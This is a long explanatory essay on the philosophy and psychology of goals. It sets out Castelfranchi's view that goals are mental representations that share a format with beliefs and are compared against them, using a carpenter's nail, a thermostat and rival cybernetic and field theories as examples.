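# Goals as mental representations, and how they relate to beliefs

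## What is being claimed about goals and beliefs

In psychology and the philosophy of mind, a goal explains why a person or an animal keeps working towards one outcome and not another. Theorists disagree about what kind of thing a goal is. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, has worked on the question since the 1970s. He and his colleagues hold that a goal is a mental representation, a state inside the agent that stands for a possible state of the world and steers behaviour towards it. They also hold that goals are the same sort of representation as beliefs, and that agents find out whether the world is as they want it by comparing their beliefs with their goals.

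### A nail and a board

A carpenter is hammering a nail into a board. The head is 5 mm above the wood, and she believes it is. Her goal is for it to be flush, at 0 mm. She strikes the nail, looks, and strikes again until the head is flush. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram used a similar example in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). Castelfranchi points out in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022) that the goal in their version was a mental image, which the person compares with the nail as she sees it.

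Castelfranchi distinguishes a goal from its *goal-object*, the thing or state in the world that the goal is about. On his account, a carpenter hammering in a nail has had her goal since before the first blow. The goal-object is the flush nail, which doesn't exist while she is hammering and never will if the nail bends, so it can't be the same thing as her goal.

Everyday English uses "goal" for both a mental representation and the thing it represents. Merriam-Webster's entry for *goal* covers the end that effort aims at, the net that players shoot into, the act of getting the ball in, the resulting score and the finish of a race. The word comes from a Middle English term for a boundary or limit, and its first known use, from 1531, is for the end of a race. Most of these goals are things or events that anyone can see on the field. If someone asks a carpenter what her goal is, "a flush nail"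 is a good answer, but it makes the goal sound like a physical object. People are much less likely to make this mistake about beliefs. If asked what she believes, the carpenter might say "the nail is sticking out", and nobody would think the belief itself was in the board.

Researchers also use the word "goal" in different ways. According to Gollwitzer's encyclopedia entry *Goals*, psychologists who study animals usually mean the objective goal, an incentive such as food that the researcher picks as a reference point for describing what the animal does. Those who study humans usually mean the subjective goal, which belongs to the person. In *Motor Representation in Goal Ascription*, Sinigaglia and Butterfill use the word for the outcome that an action aims at. They argue that an observer can sometimes identify this outcome, and so ascribe a goal, without first knowing anything about the other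 person's mental states. Many psychologists do not define the term at all. Elliot and Fryer complained of this, according to Ramnerö and Törneke's *On Having a Goal* (2014), and defined a goal as a representation, in the organism's mind, of something in the future that it has committed itself to approaching or avoiding.

### Content, format and use

A *representation* here is an internal state that stands for something and can be wrong or unfulfilled. The carpenter's belief is wrong if the head is actually 7 mm above the wood, and her goal is unfulfilled as long as the head is above the wood at all.

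The *content* of a representation is what it is about, for instance that the nail is flush with the board. Its *format* is the kind of code that carries the content. The carpenter might represent the flush nail as a picture of an unbroken surface, as the sentence "the head is level with the wood", as the number 0 on a scale of millimetres, or as a motor command for the last light tap. Any of these could do the same job, though perhaps not equally well.

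Two representations can be about the same thing and still differ in what an agent can easily do with them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) takes the distinction between an expression's form and its meaning from linguistics and applies it to goals. One of its examples is a person who wants to eat out less. Wanting to cook at home more means nearly the same thing, but it is probably a better goal to plan from, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. These goals differ in form even if both are represented in the same format, as sentences. The same point applies to representations in different formats.

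Representations also differ in how the agent *uses* them. Suppose the carpenter finishes the job, looks at the result and believes that the head is at 0 mm. This belief has the same content as the goal she had a minute ago, but a different role. A *belief* is a representation that the agent uses as a record of how the world is, was or will be. A *goal*, on Castelfranchi's account, is a representation of a state that has the function of steering the agent's behaviour towards that state.

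Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, define a goal more fully as an anticipatory internal representation of a state of the world, with "the potential for and the function of (eventually) constraining/governing" behaviour towards realising that state. The words "potential" and "eventually" allow for goals that aren't currently guiding behaviour, such as the carpenter's goal of repairing the roof next summer. "Function" refers to what the representation is for, so a representation can fail to guide behaviour and still be a goal.

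### Five misunderstandings

In 2011 Castelfranchi gave a lecture to a conference on artificial agents. One of the slides, in Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, lists what he called the "basic misunderstandings" about goals. It makes five corrections:

- **"Representation" does not mean "knowledge".** Castelfranchi complains of a "Ptolemaic" picture of the mind, with knowledge at the centre and everything else in orbit, in which people hear "information" or "representation" and think only of what the agent knows. He would put goal-directed action at the centre. The carpenter's image of a flush nail records no fact about the board, and it is a representation anyway.
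- **A representation need not be propositional,** that is, it need not have the structure of a sentence. It can be an image or a pattern of expected sensation.
- **The representation is not the goal's object.** The slide credits this point to "S. Tommaso", Thomas Aquinas, without citing a passage. Castelfranchi's wording here treats "object" and "content" as the same thing. The nail shows why it helps to keep them apart: the content is *that the nail is flush*, which the carpenter can have in mind at any time, and the goal-object is the flush nail, which has to wait for the hammer.
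- **Agents do not have to pursue their goals.** A person can have the goal that tomorrow be sunny and can do nothing except hope. A person can also let something happen that she could have prevented, or leave the job to someone else.
- **Goals are not the same as desires,** which are only one kind of goal.

Castelfranchi disagrees with Elliot and Fryer about whether a goal must be pursued. Their definition requires commitment to approaching or avoiding something, and it is hard to see how anyone could commit to approaching good weather. Noba's textbook chapter *Motives and Goals* defines a goal as a cognitive representation of a desired state, which doesn't require commitment, though Castelfranchi would want to remove the word "desired".

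### Desires and intentions

Castelfranchi uses *desire* to mean a goal that arises in the agent and is pleasant to imagine. If the carpenter looks forward to running a hand over the smooth board, she has a desire. If she is levelling the nail because the foreman told her to, her goal came from outside, and she may not enjoy imagining it. Duties, promises and requests all produce goals of this sort. A felt need starts from a present unpleasant sensation, such as thirst.

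Many philosophers, and builders of software agents who follow the "belief-desire-intention" model, use "desire" much more broadly, for every state of wanting. The Rome group has also varied in its usage. Paglieri and Castelfranchi's 2006 slides equate desires with active goals in general, while the 2011 lecture uses the narrower sense.

An *intention* is a goal that the agent has chosen and joined to a plan of action. Paglieri and Castelfranchi describe how a goal becomes an intention through stages that depend heavily on beliefs. First, something activates the goal, as when the carpenter notices the nail. She keeps pursuing the goal only if she does not believe that the nail is already flush, that it will sink in by itself, or that flattening it is impossible. Next, the goal has to win out over others, such as going to lunch, as she weighs the drawbacks, value and urgency of each option.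 Finally, before she can start, she must not believe that she lacks the skill or that there is no hammer. Paglieri and Castelfranchi leave open whether the stages occur in this order, and suggest the sequence may be a tidy reconstruction of processes that run in parallel.

For an intention about the future, they write the result as a definition:

FDI(*p*) if and only if C-GOAL(*p*) and C-GOAL(*A*) and Bel(*A* is a means for *p*)

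Here FDI stands for "future-directed intention", C-GOAL for a chosen goal and Bel for a belief. The state that the agent wants is *p*, and the action is *A*. The carpenter intends to get the nail flush when she has chosen the goals of getting it flush and of hammering, and believes that hammering will get it flush. For an intention that she is acting on now, the goal of hammering must also have passed the check on skill and tools. The journal version, Castelfranchi and Paglieri's *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (2007), contrasts the Rome group's view that an intention is made up of goals and beliefs with the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are basic states of mind, on a par with beliefs and desires.

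The compound has properties that a bare goal lacks. The carpenter can want to finish the board by noon and to be at lunch by noon, but she cannot sensibly intend both. Once she has an intention, it takes priority over new competing goals and ties up some of her time and materials. Castelfranchi (2014) similarly argues in *Intentions in the Light of Goals* that intentions do more than motivate and regulate the actions they lead to.

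### Three claims

The thesis about goals and beliefs is really three claims, and a person can accept some of them without the others.

The *representation claim* is that a goal is an internal representation, rather than the flush nail itself or a mere pattern in the hammering. It leaves much open, including what goals represent. Castelfranchi thinks they represent states of the world. Abel and Ho, who also think that goals are representations, work mainly with the mathematics of reinforcement learning, where goals are expressed as numerical rewards. They suggest that these numbers stand for a ranking of policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. On that reading, the carpenter's goal would rank "strike until level" above "strike twice and leave".

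The *shared-format thesis* is that no representational format belongs only to goals or only to beliefs, and that the two differ in how the agent uses them. Philosophers often describe this as a difference in "direction of fit", because a belief should change to fit the world, while the world should change to fit a goal. Castelfranchi defends part of the thesis against the philosopher Kathy Wilkes, who concluded that only creatures with language can represent goals. He replies that both knowledge and goals can take the form of mental images, and he gives emptying a glass and turning off the stove as examples of goals that need no words. He concedes that a goal about one's own mind, such as the goal of sticking to a goal, probably does need an abstract, language-like code.

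The *comparison claim* is that goals and beliefs must be comparable. The carpenter believes 5 mm and wants 0 mm, and unless something in her can compare the two, she can't tell that there is work to do or when to stop. According to Castelfranchi's 2011 slides, an agent does nothing if a stimulus means that the goal is satisfied, and acts if it means that the goal is not satisfied. Miller, Galanter and Pribram built their loop of testing and acting on the same idea. Comparison also matters beyond control. In a 2008 commentary on Susan Hurley's model of action and social understanding, Paglieri and Castelfranchi objected that Hurley had given goals a role only in controlling action, and had left out their role in evaluation and motivation. A person who hoped for sun and wakes to rain can't change the weather, but she can still compare it with what she wanted and judge that it falls short.

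The shared-format thesis and the comparison claim both depend on the representation claim, because without a representation in the agent there is nothing to have a format or be compared. But the first two do not depend on each other. Someone could hold that goals are representations in a code of their own, perhaps a motor code, and that the brain translates between codes whenever it needs to make a comparison. Someone else could accept the shared format but doubt that comparison is essential, because a carpenter whose goal set off six blows, without looking in between, would often end up with a flush nail.

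Castelfranchi states his position most fully in his 2012 chapter "Goals, the true center of cognition", which surveys decades of his research on goals. It is the last chapter of *The Goals of Cognition*, a collection of essays in his honour edited by Paglieri, Tummolini and colleagues.

This view has three main rivals. Behaviourists place goals in behaviour and its history. B. F. Skinner, whom Ramnerö and Törneke quote, held that there is "no *current goal*" to take into account, and that talk of goals is shorthand for the consequences that similar behaviour has had in the past. Other theorists agree that goals are representations but think they are a special kind, closer to commands or values than to anything that could be true or false. Still others treat goals as a kind of belief, so that wanting the nail flush means believing that this would be good, or predicting that it will happen.

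## Goals as representations that regulate action

When we explain an action by its goal, we explain something happening now by something that hasn't happened yet. A carpenter lifts her hammer to drive a nail flush, but the nail still sticks out. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* lists how a future state can cause a current event among the hard questions about purposeful behaviour. Those who think that goals are representations answer that a future state can't do this and doesn't need to, because a state of the carpenter's mind moves her arm. That state exists before the blow and represents the nail as it will be afterwards.

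### Last in execution, first in thought

The answer is old, although its first defenders didn't mean quite what Castelfranchi means by it. Pasnau (2001), in *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality*, follows the debate through the later Middle Ages. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas considered the objection that an end can't be a cause, because a cause comes before its effect and an end comes last. He replied that an end comes last in execution but first in the agent's thoughts, and that this is how it has the character of a cause. Spinoza raised much the same objection four centuries later, complaining that explanation by ends turns nature upside down because it makes the later event the cause of the earlier one.

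Pasnau warns against reading this reply as the modern view, on which only the thought of the end is a cause. Aquinas still calls the end itself a cause, even if it contributes only through the agent's thoughts. Avicenna, whose account most later writers adopted, held that an end exists both in reality and in the soul, and is a cause only as it exists in the soul. On this account, an end causes itself to come into existence. So Castelfranchi can take the order of events from Aquinas, but probably not the metaphysics.

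William Ockham disliked Avicenna's solution. He argued that a man who takes walks for his health wants real health, outside the soul, not health as it exists in his thoughts. Ockham concluded that the end is the external thing, and that something can be a cause without existing, as long as someone loves or desires it. Pasnau finds this more plausible than it sounds. People can think about things that don't exist, so perhaps such things can also motivate them.

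Ockham is right about what people want, and the representational view can agree with him. The carpenter wants a flush nail in the board, not the picture of it in her head, which she already has. But what moves her arm is a separate question. If the nail bends on the fourth blow, there is never a flush nail, yet her first three blows were just like those on a nail that went in. Whatever produced those blows must have been present in both cases. Her representation was, and the flush nail was not. Ockham himself granted that an end can't move anyone to act unless it somehow exists in the soul. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the wanted thing should also be called a cause.

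### What the definition requires

Paglieri and Castelfranchi define a goal as an "anticipatory internal representation of a state of the world" whose function is to govern behaviour.

*Anticipatory* distinguishes goals from perceptions. When the carpenter sees the nail, the nail causes what she sees, but her mind produces the image of the flush nail from memory, recombination and imagination. Castelfranchi calls such representations "endogenous". *Internal* excludes purposes that exist only in an observer's description or in the plans of whoever made the hammer. A goal can succeed or fail because the *state of the world* it represents either obtains or doesn't.

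Goals differ from forecasts in that their function is to govern behaviour. If the carpenter expects rain at noon, she has an anticipatory representation of a state of the world, but its function isn't to bring the rain about. Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, doubts that neuroscience can yet make this distinction. If a brain area is active when a person anticipates a benefit, the activity might reflect a prediction of the benefit or the goal of getting it. The difference matters for questions such as whether a kind act was altruistic, because someone who helps a neighbour may foresee gratitude without having helped in order to get it.

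Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, reaches a similar definition but starts from the philosopher Michael Smith's arguments for the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Wiegman defines a goal as a unified representation that sets both the criteria for selecting behaviour and the conditions under which the action is satisfied. It is unified because the same representation makes hammering a better choice than sanding and determines when the job is done.

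### The loop, one blow at a time

The Rome group took its idea of governing from cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. It names as its sources Arturo Rosenblueth, who co-wrote a 1943 definition of purpose in terms of feedback, and Miller, Galanter and Pribram's *Plans and the structure of behavior* (1960). Behaviourist psychology at the time explained learned behaviour by the reflex arc, in which a stimulus sets off a response. Miller and his co-authors thought that "some mediating organization of experience is necessary" between the two. According to Bloom, they set out to describe how an organism's internal representation of its universe controls its actions. They replaced the reflex with a four-step loop of test, operate, test and exit.

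With the nail, the loop might run like this.

| Step | Height of the head | Difference from the goal | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 5 mm | 5 mm | She starts hammering |
| Operate, then test | 2 mm | 2 mm | She strikes again, more gently |
| Operate, then test | 0 mm | None | She stops (exit) |

The goal starts the action at the first test. The carpenter sees the nail's head 5 mm above the wood, which doesn't match her image of an unbroken surface, so she hammers. Without that image, seeing the nail's height would give her no reason to hammer.

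The goal guides her while she operates. From a simple "match" or "no match", she would learn only whether to go on. She learns more by measuring the difference, because a gap that has shrunk from 5 mm to 2 mm means that hammering works and that the next blow should be lighter. Castelfranchi separates goals that a person can reach by degrees, such as being rich, from all-or-nothing goals, such as marrying Paul. Levelling a nail is a goal she reaches by degrees until the last tap, when it becomes all-or-nothing. The goal can also change what she does. If she strikes too hard and drives the head 1 mm below the surface, more hammering will only increase the difference, so she has to put the hammer down and pull the nail up.

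The carpenter stops at the last test because the world now matches the goal state she represented before she began. A simple reflex has no equivalent step. A knee jerk ends when the leg has kicked, whether or not the kick achieved anything.

Operating can contain smaller loops. To strike the nail, she has to lift the hammer until it is high enough and then bring it down until it hits. Each movement has its own test and its own goal.

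### The same nail, and nails that never were

The loop supports the representational view by explaining how the same stimulus can lead to different actions. If two carpenters see the same nail with its head 5 mm above the wood, the one who wants it flush will hammer it, while the one who wants to hang a picture on it will leave it, because 5 mm is exactly right for that. Castelfranchi holds that an agent is autonomous from its environment because the effect of a stimulus depends on what it means for the agent's goal.

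The example alone shows only that something inside the two carpenters differs, which could be tiredness or training. The case for a representation gets stronger if both are then given a flush nail, and the carpenter who was hammering rests while the other reaches for the pliers. A general difference in energy or habit would make the same carpenter more active at any nail height. Instead, who acts depends on the height of the nail, as it would if each carpenter had a standard for how high the head should be.

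Another argument for treating goals as representations is that people pursue goals nobody has reached before. The first people to build an aeroplane had never flown in one, so that result could not have rewarded them in the past. Geometers tried for some two thousand years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle with compass and straightedge, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it can't be done. No state of the world could have been their goal, because the construction can't exist, but the goal could have been an ordinary representation that happened to be unfulfillable.

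This argument doesn't rule out every account based on past reward. A geometer who had been praised for earlier constructions had already succeeded at something similar, and it is fair to ask how much that similarity can explain. It is harder to see what makes the constructions similar without mentioning what the geometer was trying to construct.

### Purposes that nobody represents

Much purposeful behaviour doesn't involve goals in this sense, as Castelfranchi stresses. An *external function* is an effect that explains why a behaviour persists, through selection or reinforcement, even though the agent doesn't represent that effect.

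Castelfranchi's standard example is eating. Food supplies protein, carbohydrates and vitamins, and animals that ate survived to have offspring that also ate. Eating therefore exists partly because it provides these nutrients. Yet people discovered them only recently, and few of us sit down to dinner thinking about protein. Castelfranchi says that we eat from hunger, for pleasure or out of habit. He calls these internal motives "cognitive mediators" of eating's function, because they lead us to take in nutrients even when that isn't our goal.

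An action's function can differ from the goal of the person who performs it. A couple who use contraception achieve what they want from sex while preventing it from serving its biological function. Social roles also have functions, and a defence lawyer who privately hopes for a conviction has a goal that conflicts with the function of the job. On Castelfranchi's account, most people in these cases have no internal conflict, because they mentally represent the goal but not the function. They would have one if functions were just goals at a deeper level.

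Castelfranchi applies the same reasoning to utility and pleasure, which economists and philosophers have proposed as everyone's ultimate goals. He calls these *pseudo-goals*. A person wants esteem, power or love, and the mechanism that chooses between them may be built to favour the greatest expected value without the person having "maximise value" as a goal. He adds that people achieve many goals, especially duties, without feeling pleasure, and that a control loop can work without it. He thinks pleasure is mainly a learning signal that marks a result as worth having as a goal next time.

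Castelfranchi admits that nobody has unified the evolutionary and cybernetic kinds of purpose, and he calls this a serious obstacle for a science of goals. It is also an obstacle for his own definition, which contains the word "function". If a representation gets its function from natural selection, every goal is a goal because of a purpose that nobody represents. If "function" only means the representation's place in a control loop, the definition is clearer, but it depends heavily on what counts as a control loop.

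### Expecting a result without aiming at it

Behaviour can involve a represented result and still not be goal-driven. A driver sees brake lights ahead and her foot goes to the pedal. She expects the car to slow down, and if it didn't she would be alarmed. It looks as though she braked in order to slow down. Castelfranchi thinks that this is often the wrong description, and that what operates in the driver is an *anticipatory classifier*, a rule of the form:

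condition → action + expectation

Here the condition is the brake lights, the action is pressing the pedal, and the expectation is the feeling of the car slowing. The rule gets stronger when that feeling comes as expected and weaker when it doesn't. Castelfranchi uses the idea to explain why the conditioning that Skinner studied looks so purposeful, and to suggest that even conditioned behaviour may involve representations.

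A classifier starts with a condition in the world, which triggers the action and the expectation together. A goal-driven process instead starts with the goal, compares it with the world, and searches for an action only if the two don't match. On this description, the difference should show when a car's brakes fail. A driver with only the classifier is left with a disappointed expectation and a weaker habit of braking. If she also has the goal of stopping, the mismatch remains, so she pulls the handbrake or steers for the grass verge. Real drivers have both, so an ordinary drive reveals little about which one is controlling their actions.

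Behaviour can shift between intentional and automatic control. Learner drivers decide to stop at a red light, but after a few months they stop automatically. If an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on, the automatic response no longer fits, and the driver has to form an intention again.

Castelfranchi also uses classifiers to explain why people act against their own preferences. For example, a woman might avoid parties, wish she didn't, and feel relief each time she stays at home. Castelfranchi, who notes that he isn't a clinician, conjectures that relief is the expected result in a classifier and that each quiet evening confirms this expectation, although she never made relief her goal. He finds unbelievable the theory that she has unconsciously weighed the options and found staying in to be better.

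Because of this distinction, the representational view can't count every anticipatory representation of a result as a goal. Anyone who wants to show that an animal has goals must show more than that it expects things. Goals also control less of ordinary action than the carpenter's loop suggests. Somebody who intends to open a door doesn't intend each bend of the fingers or shift of the feet. Castelfranchi thinks that classifiers carry out these small movements, and that an intention works by activating the classifiers.

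### Hoping for sun

Some goals never lead to action. A person who wants tomorrow to be sunny can't make it so, and this goal is *passive*. The definition covers it only because of the word "potential", and the fit is a little awkward, since it is hard to say how a wish about the weather has the potential to govern behaviour.

The other kind of passive goal that Castelfranchi describes, in which the result depends on the agent doing nothing, is less awkward. Suppose the carpenter sees her apprentice about to level the nail. She could stop him, but she wants the nail level, so she does nothing. Her goal is still governing her behaviour, because she would step in if he picked up a saw instead, even though from outside she looks just like someone who doesn't care about the nail. The line between this and active pursuit isn't sharp either, because, as Castelfranchi points out, every action relies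 on something outside the agent to complete it. Even the best hammering works only if the wood doesn't split.

The commentary on Hurley better accounts for the hope about the weather by proposing that goals also evaluate and motivate. In *More than control freaks*, Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2008) thought that an account could not explain deliberation or the understanding of other people's actions if it confined goals to a homeostatic mechanism, one that keeps some quantity steady. Others had similar doubts, and Kiverstein and Clark devoted one of the four sections of their response to the commentaries to critics who found control theory too limited for the study of social cognition.

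In its evaluative role, a goal is a standard for judging events, so the same rain can be bad for one person and good for the farmer next door. Emotions such as disappointment also depend on such standards. In Castelfranchi's view, goals give knowledge its value too. A carpenter who has to drive a nail into a board has reason to find out whether it is oak or pine, which would otherwise be trivia.

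Pezzulo and Castelfranchi (2009), in *Thinking as the Control of Imagination*, start with a simple control model of goal-directed action and then add the problem of selecting among several actions. They argue that this is when a system needs motivation, along with the ability to inhibit some actions, monitor its progress and keep things in working memory. Unlike a thermostat that can only heat, a carpenter who could hammer a nail, take a lunch break or talk to an angry customer needs some way to rank these actions. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi also suggest that thinking consists largely of using the mechanisms of action control offline, to control simulations instead of movements.

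All this fits poorly with a definition that mentions only the governing of behaviour. One could widen the definition, or one could treat evaluation as a by-product and say that we judge the weather with mechanisms whose function is to direct action. The second option keeps the theory simple and seems closer to what the Rome group intends, but it makes the hope for sun a rather marginal example of a goal.

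### How beliefs turn a goal into an intention

In *Reasons*, Castelfranchi (1996) wrote that beliefs determine the career of a goal step by step, from its "firing" to its satisfaction or abandonment. In their 2006 talk, Paglieri and Castelfranchi postulated that a cognitive agent can't activate, keep, prefer, plan for or pursue a goal without pertinent beliefs to support it. They then sorted these beliefs by the stage at which each affects the goal.

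| Stage | Beliefs she needs | Beliefs that would block the goal | The goal is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | There is a damp patch on the ceiling | | Active |
| Evaluation | | The roof is already sound; someone else will mend it; nobody can mend it | Pursuable |
| Deliberation | A dry house matters; it must happen before autumn | It costs too much; it clashes with something she prefers | Chosen |
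| Checking | Relaying the slates will stop the leak | She lacks the skill; she has no ladder | Executive |

Many of these conditions require only the absence of a belief. The carpenter can climb up with no idea whether she will succeed, as long as she doesn't believe that the roof can't be mended. The software-agent models that Paglieri and Castelfranchi wanted to improve on have far fewer conditions. In those models, a rational agent can't intend something it believes is impossible or already true, and the only other beliefs it needs are about which means lead to which ends.

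Goals can clash in several ways. Some are incompatible, such as covering the same roof with slate and with thatch. Others compete for resources, as when a homeowner wants a new roof and a new van but may have money for only one. Goals can also be alternative means to the same end. Patching the leak and replacing the roof are both ways to get a dry house, so doing one makes the other unnecessary.

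Each kind of goal contains the one before it, which Paglieri and Castelfranchi write roughly as follows:

P-GOAL(*p*) = GOAL(*p*) and no blocking belief from evaluation

C-GOAL(*p*) = P-GOAL(*p*), no prohibitive cost, and no incompatible goal that the agent prefers

E-GOAL(*p*) = C-GOAL(*p*) and no blocking belief from checking

PDI(*p*) if and only if C-GOAL(*p*) and E-GOAL(*A*) and Bel(*A* is a means for *p*)

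P-GOAL, C-GOAL and E-GOAL stand for pursuable, chosen and executive goals. A present-directed intention (PDI) differs from a future-directed one only in that the goal of doing *A* must be executive, not merely chosen. A carpenter without a ladder can intend in February to mend the roof in June, but she needs the ladder in June to have a present-directed intention to mend it.

Castelfranchi notes that an intention can fail through its action or its outcome. Someone repairing a leaking roof may never get the slates up, or may lay them perfectly and find that the water was coming in round the chimney. After acting, the agent revises her beliefs and looks for what went wrong with the plan. A change of belief can also return a goal to an earlier stage at any time, putting it in what Castelfranchi calls a "waiting room", or lead the agent to drop it altogether. He concludes that changing what such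 agents do requires changing their goals, which in turn requires changing their beliefs.

That is too strong, and some of the evidence against it comes from Castelfranchi himself. The 2006 talk lists as an open problem for the model that emotional arousal might activate a goal without any belief. By 2014 he had accepted this. His later list of what can activate a goal includes a physiological stimulus, an impulse and an emotion, as well as a new belief. He also allows that a felt need can change a decision by raising the value of a goal. A carpenter who gets thirstier wants water more, even though she has not come to believe anything new about it. The postulate is more plausible for the later stages, because it is hard to imagine someone choosing and planning a roof repair without any beliefs about roofs.

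### The thermostat

When a thermostat set to 20 degrees registers a room temperature of 17, it runs the heating until the room reaches 20. The setting starts, guides and stops the heating, just as the carpenter's image does with her hammering. If that is enough for having a goal, then a thermostat has goals, and critics will say that the definition is flawed.

Castelfranchi agrees that the set-point is a true goal in the cybernetic sense, but he denies that everything a heating system achieves is one of its goals. Its designers also built it to waste as little fuel as possible, and it does save fuel, but low consumption is only a pseudo-goal because the system doesn't represent or pursue it. If someone turns the dial to 18, the system works to keep the room at 18. To make it less fuel-efficient, someone would have to rebuild it, because no part of it represents a level of consumption.

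The definition still excludes a lot, so the objection that it counts everything as a goal fails. It also doesn't imply that a thermostat has even a simple mind. A thermostat lacks almost everything in the table of stages: it has no beliefs about whether 20 degrees is possible, can't weigh warmth against another end, and can't hope for anything.

In an old mechanical thermostat, the "representation" of 20 degrees is the position of a screw. A sceptic may say that the screw just causes the heating to switch off at a certain point, and that we don't need to add that it stands for anything. If that is right, the loop alone doesn't establish that goals are representations, and the argument has to rely on what people can do and thermostats can't, such as pursuing states they have only imagined. Castelfranchi's willingness to include the thermostat gives the view a clear minimum case, but not a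 very persuasive one.

### Who looks at the picture?

The loop may also seem to require an observer inside the head. The carpenter has an image of a flush nail and sees the real one, and something has to detect that they differ. If an observer in her head compares the two and wants them to match, then that observer also has a goal, and needs another observer inside it to make its own comparison. Philosophers call this the homunculus problem, after the little man in the head.

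The thermostat raised a problem for this view, but it also shows how a goal can be compared with the actual state without an inner observer. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and breaks an electrical contact when it reaches a certain bend. Nobody inside reads the temperature and checks it against the dial. A *comparator*, a mechanism that takes a represented actual state and a represented goal state and outputs whether or how far they differ, can be just as simple. Robertson and Powers model all behaviour this way, as the control of perception by a hierarchy of negative-feedback loops, in which the output of a higher loop is the set-point of a lower one. The goal of a flush nail sets a goal for the arm, which sets goals for the muscles. The loops get simpler at each lower level, whereas a regress of observers would need someone equally clever at every level.

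The set-point at the top still has to come from somewhere. According to Castelfranchi, evolution builds in some goals, while people learn some, adopt some from other people, and discover some by reasoning about means. None of these sources requires an inner observer who already has the goal.

The reply is most convincing when the two things being compared are simple quantities. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and touches a contact at a point set by the dial, so the comparison requires no understanding. The carpenter may have to compare how a board looks with what the foreman told her an hour ago, which a metal strip cannot do.

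## The view that goals lie outside the agent or in its behaviour

The Rome group took its control loop from cybernetics, but the founders of cybernetics didn't put goals inside the agent. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined a goal as a condition that a behaving thing reaches in relation to something else. Other theorists have since located goals in physical fields around the agent, or in patterns in its behaviour. If one of these accounts is right, a carpenter can have the goal of getting a nail flush without representing that goal, and she may have nothing inside her to compare with what she sees.

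### A final condition and its signals

Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to classify the behaviour of animals and machines in the same terms. They looked only at what an object does to its surroundings and how this relates to what the surroundings do to it, and ignored its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" with another object or event, in time or in space.

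Rosenblueth and colleagues counted target-seeking torpedoes as purposeful in their own right, because they move towards a final condition, which is hitting the ship. They did not count clocks, because although people build clocks for a purpose, the hands don't move towards any final condition. They did not count guns either, since someone can aim a gun at a target or fire it at random.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that an object needs "signals from the goal" at some point in order to reach it. A torpedo, for example, might steer by the noise of its target's engines. In what they called teleological behaviour, the object receives these signals continuously and corrects itself according to its error, the difference between its present state and the final one. A snake striking at a frog moves too fast to correct itself this way, so signals from the frog can help only before the strike.

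Although this account was officially about behaviour alone, it led to a hypothesis about the brain. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light but turns too far. The larger error makes it swing back harder and overshoot by more, until it misses the light. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

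The definition is attractive because it covers a cat and a torpedo without crediting the torpedo with a mind. It also needs no cause that comes after its effect, because the signals arrive before the goal is reached. But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" doesn't stick to behaviour consistently. It also calls the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact", and says that a person who lifts a glass selects a purpose and not a set of muscle contractions. A purpose that someone selects before moving sounds a lot like a goal in Castelfranchi's sense.

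### Steering by a larger field

In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) propose field theory, the view that a larger physical structure, or field, steers each goal-directed thing from outside. From earlier writers, chiefly the philosopher Ernest Nagel, they take two marks of goal-directedness, *persistence* (returning to a course after a disturbance) and *plasticity* (finding the course from different starting points).

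A dung beetle shows both. After making a ball of dung, it has to get away from the pile before other beetles steal the ball. It travels in a straight line, which keeps it from circling back, and holds that line over stones and through grass. Babcock and McShea report that some beetles steer by the Milky Way. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles lost their way.

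Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that a purely internal guide would serve the beetle much worse than the sky does. If the beetle had a map in its brain, any mismatch with the real ground could send it the wrong way. If it had a stored sequence of footfalls, the first stone that knocked it sideways could ruin the rest. The sky is overhead wherever the beetle ends up, so the beetle can use it to recover from any mistake. A sunflower that follows the sun through the day also depends on light from outside.

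The fields can include ones that physicists don't study. Cells in an embryo move and change type along chemical gradients far larger than any cell. Caribou herds move to where there are fewer mosquitoes. Alaskan Arctic mosquitoes weigh about 44,000 tonnes in total at their summer peak and can take 300 millilitres of blood from one caribou in a day, so Babcock and McShea treat them as a field with a gradient. Babcock and McShea also accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is minimally goal-directed.

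Babcock and McShea count the signals from navigation satellites as a field, and this example shows both the strength of the theory and its main weakness. A car with satellite navigation is plastic, because it can start anywhere, and persistent, because it finds a new route after a wrong turn. It can do both because the signals reach it wherever it goes. But every car gets the same signals, and a receiver can use them to work out where it is, not where the driver wants to go. If two cars at the same junction are heading for the airport and the beach, it is because their drivers typed in different destinations.

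Sea turtles raise the same problem. They use the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched, and Babcock and McShea hold that this field is a turtle's only source of information about the right course. Yet two turtles from different beaches could meet at the same point in the field and swim off in different directions. The field explains how a turtle can find its beach from anywhere, but the turtle must also carry something that distinguishes that beach from others.

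Babcock and McShea answer that some fields are inside the organism. They compare two swimmers moving away from the shore. A current is carrying one of them, and the other is swimming out to escape noisy children. In the second swimmer, they say, a large pattern of brain activity, corresponding to a want for peace and quiet, directs the smaller motor centres within it. This field is outside the motor centres but inside the swimmer.

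That may be a good account of how brains produce goal-directed movement. But it is no longer much of an alternative to Castelfranchi's, because he could accept it and add that the pattern represents being somewhere quiet. The two views conflict only in cases where the field is outside the organism.

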